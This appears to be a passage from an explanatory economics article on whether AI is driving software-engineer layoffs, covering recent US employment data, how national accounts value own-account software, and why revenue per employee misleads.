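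Most of the fall in hiring between 2022 and 2024 probably had causes other than AI. Before 2025 most engineers who used AI had autocomplete, which raised releases by about 10% in Demirer and colleagues' data. Even if companies had used that whole gain to reduce staff, they could have cut headcount by only 9%.

The case that AI is causing layoffs is stronger from late 2025. Coding agents improved sharply then, and American companies could again deduct engineers' pay immediately, which made tax a less likely cause. The Yale Budget Lab found that layoffs in the information sector had been rising since December 2025, though it couldn't link them directly to AI. The timing fits the improvement in agents, but it also fits the fall in software companies' share prices in 2026, which put pressure on them to cut costs. Some engineers may therefore have lost their jobs because investors feared AI, before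 it could do the engineers' work.

### The newest employment figures

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, and unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The official figures came out on 4 December. Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) gives the details by industry.

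| Sector | Jobs in November 2026 | Change over three months | Change over a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | 2.74 million | −7,000 | −109,000 (−4%) |
| Professional and business services | 22.59 million | +62,000 | +197,000 (+1%) |

People often use the information sector to represent technology, and its employment has fallen to its 2015 level. But the sector includes film studios, broadcasters and telephone companies as well as software publishers. Statisticians assign each workplace to a sector by its main activity, so a programmer at a bank counts under finance. Wolf Street says many information workers have moved to similar work at workplaces in other sectors. Professional and business services, which also employs many technology workers, grew over the year, but it includes lawyers, architects and waste collectors.

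The sector has shrunk for a long time before without AI. After the dotcom crash of 2000, its employment fell for about a decade.

Counts of software developers, such as Bessen's 2.5 million in February, are more relevant to headcount. They usually come from household surveys that reach relatively few developers, so a monthly change of a few per cent may be due to chance. The clearest pattern in the recent data is that hiring is weak, especially for beginners, while the total number of developers is fairly stable. Chen and Stratton likewise found no significant change in employment at firms that adopted agents.

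### Software that nobody sells

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the output of each remaining worker should be growing faster. Oxford Economics applied this test in January 2026 and found that productivity growth had generally slowed.

The test is weak for software engineers because they make up less than 2% of American workers. If a fifth of them became unnecessary and the economy still produced as much, its output per worker would rise by only about 0.3%, which is easy to miss among normal fluctuations. January was also too early to observe the effects of the agents that companies adopted during 2026.

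A more basic difficulty is that much software has no price. A bank that writes its own payment system uses it but never sells it. National accountants call this own-account software and count it as investment, which is part of gross domestic product. Under the System of National Accounts, the international standard, statisticians value it at its market price if they can estimate one and otherwise at the cost of producing it. For the American accounts, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis also works from costs, mostly the pay of programmers and similar staff.

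Suppose the bank's only software cost is its engineers' pay, and it employs 100 engineers at $200,000 each. Their software enters the accounts as $20 million of investment. The next year, the bank uses AI to build the same amount of equally good software with 50 engineers, and this enters the accounts as $10 million. Output per engineer has doubled, but in the accounts it is $200,000 in both years because the statisticians measured output by adding up pay.

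Counting spending on AI doesn't solve the problem. If the bank pays another company $2 million for computing, the software's cost rises to $12 million. But productivity figures usually subtract what a producer buys from others, which brings the total back to $10 million and output per engineer back to $200,000.

Statisticians then adjust for changes in prices. If the same software costs half as much to make as it did last year, they should treat its price as having halved, and $10 million of software this year would equal $20 million at last year's prices. Since the bank never sells the software, statisticians can't observe its price and have to choose an index to stand in for it, and the adjusted figure depends on which index they choose. One option is an index of programmers' pay, which doesn't fall when programmers become more productive. Another is the price of software that companies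 do sell, which may change for different reasons.

| Assumed change in the price of the software | Measured output at last year's prices | Measured change in output per engineer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $10 million | None |
| −25% | $13.3 million | +33% |
| −50% | $20 million | +100% |

Under the first assumption, the accounts would show software investment collapsing at a bank that had all the software it wanted. An economist reading them could conclude that the bank had cut its engineers because it needed less software.

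The problem extends to many of the best-known technology companies. Meta uses its apps to sell advertising rather than selling them to users, so the code its engineers write is largely own-account software. Estimates of growth in real output per developer, such as Bessen's 6.0% a year, also depend on how well the price index reflects what software does. An error of two percentage points a year in the index would change the estimated growth rate by about as much.

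### Revenue per employee

Revenue per employee is easy to calculate because companies publish their revenue and usually their headcount, and it is based on money that customers paid. But it can rise without anyone producing more software.

Suppose a company has 200 employees and revenue of $100 million, or $500,000 per employee. The table shows what happens if it makes one of three changes.

| Change | Revenue | Employees | Revenue per employee |
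| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It raises prices by 10% and loses no customers | $110 million | 200 | $550,000 |
| It replaces 40 employees with contractors | $100 million | 160 | $625,000 |
| It dismisses 50 employees and spends their pay on computing | $100 million | 150 | $667,000 |

In the second case, about as many people do the work as before, but 40 of them are on another company's payroll. In the third, AI may have replaced 50 people, but the company's costs are the same, so it has gained nothing yet. Subtracting payments to contractors and computing suppliers from revenue would correct for much of the second and third changes, but not the first. Many companies don't publish these payments separately.

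Sales per employee can rise even while a business shrinks. Twitter sold about $600,000 of advertising per employee in 2021, assuming it had the same 7,500 employees as when Musk bought it. At the rate of early 2026, X would sell about $1.4 billion of advertising in a year, or about $950,000 per employee if it still had the 1,500 employees that Musk gave for 2023. Advertising sales per employee would then be more than half again as high as in 2021, although total advertising sales would have fallen by more than two-thirds.
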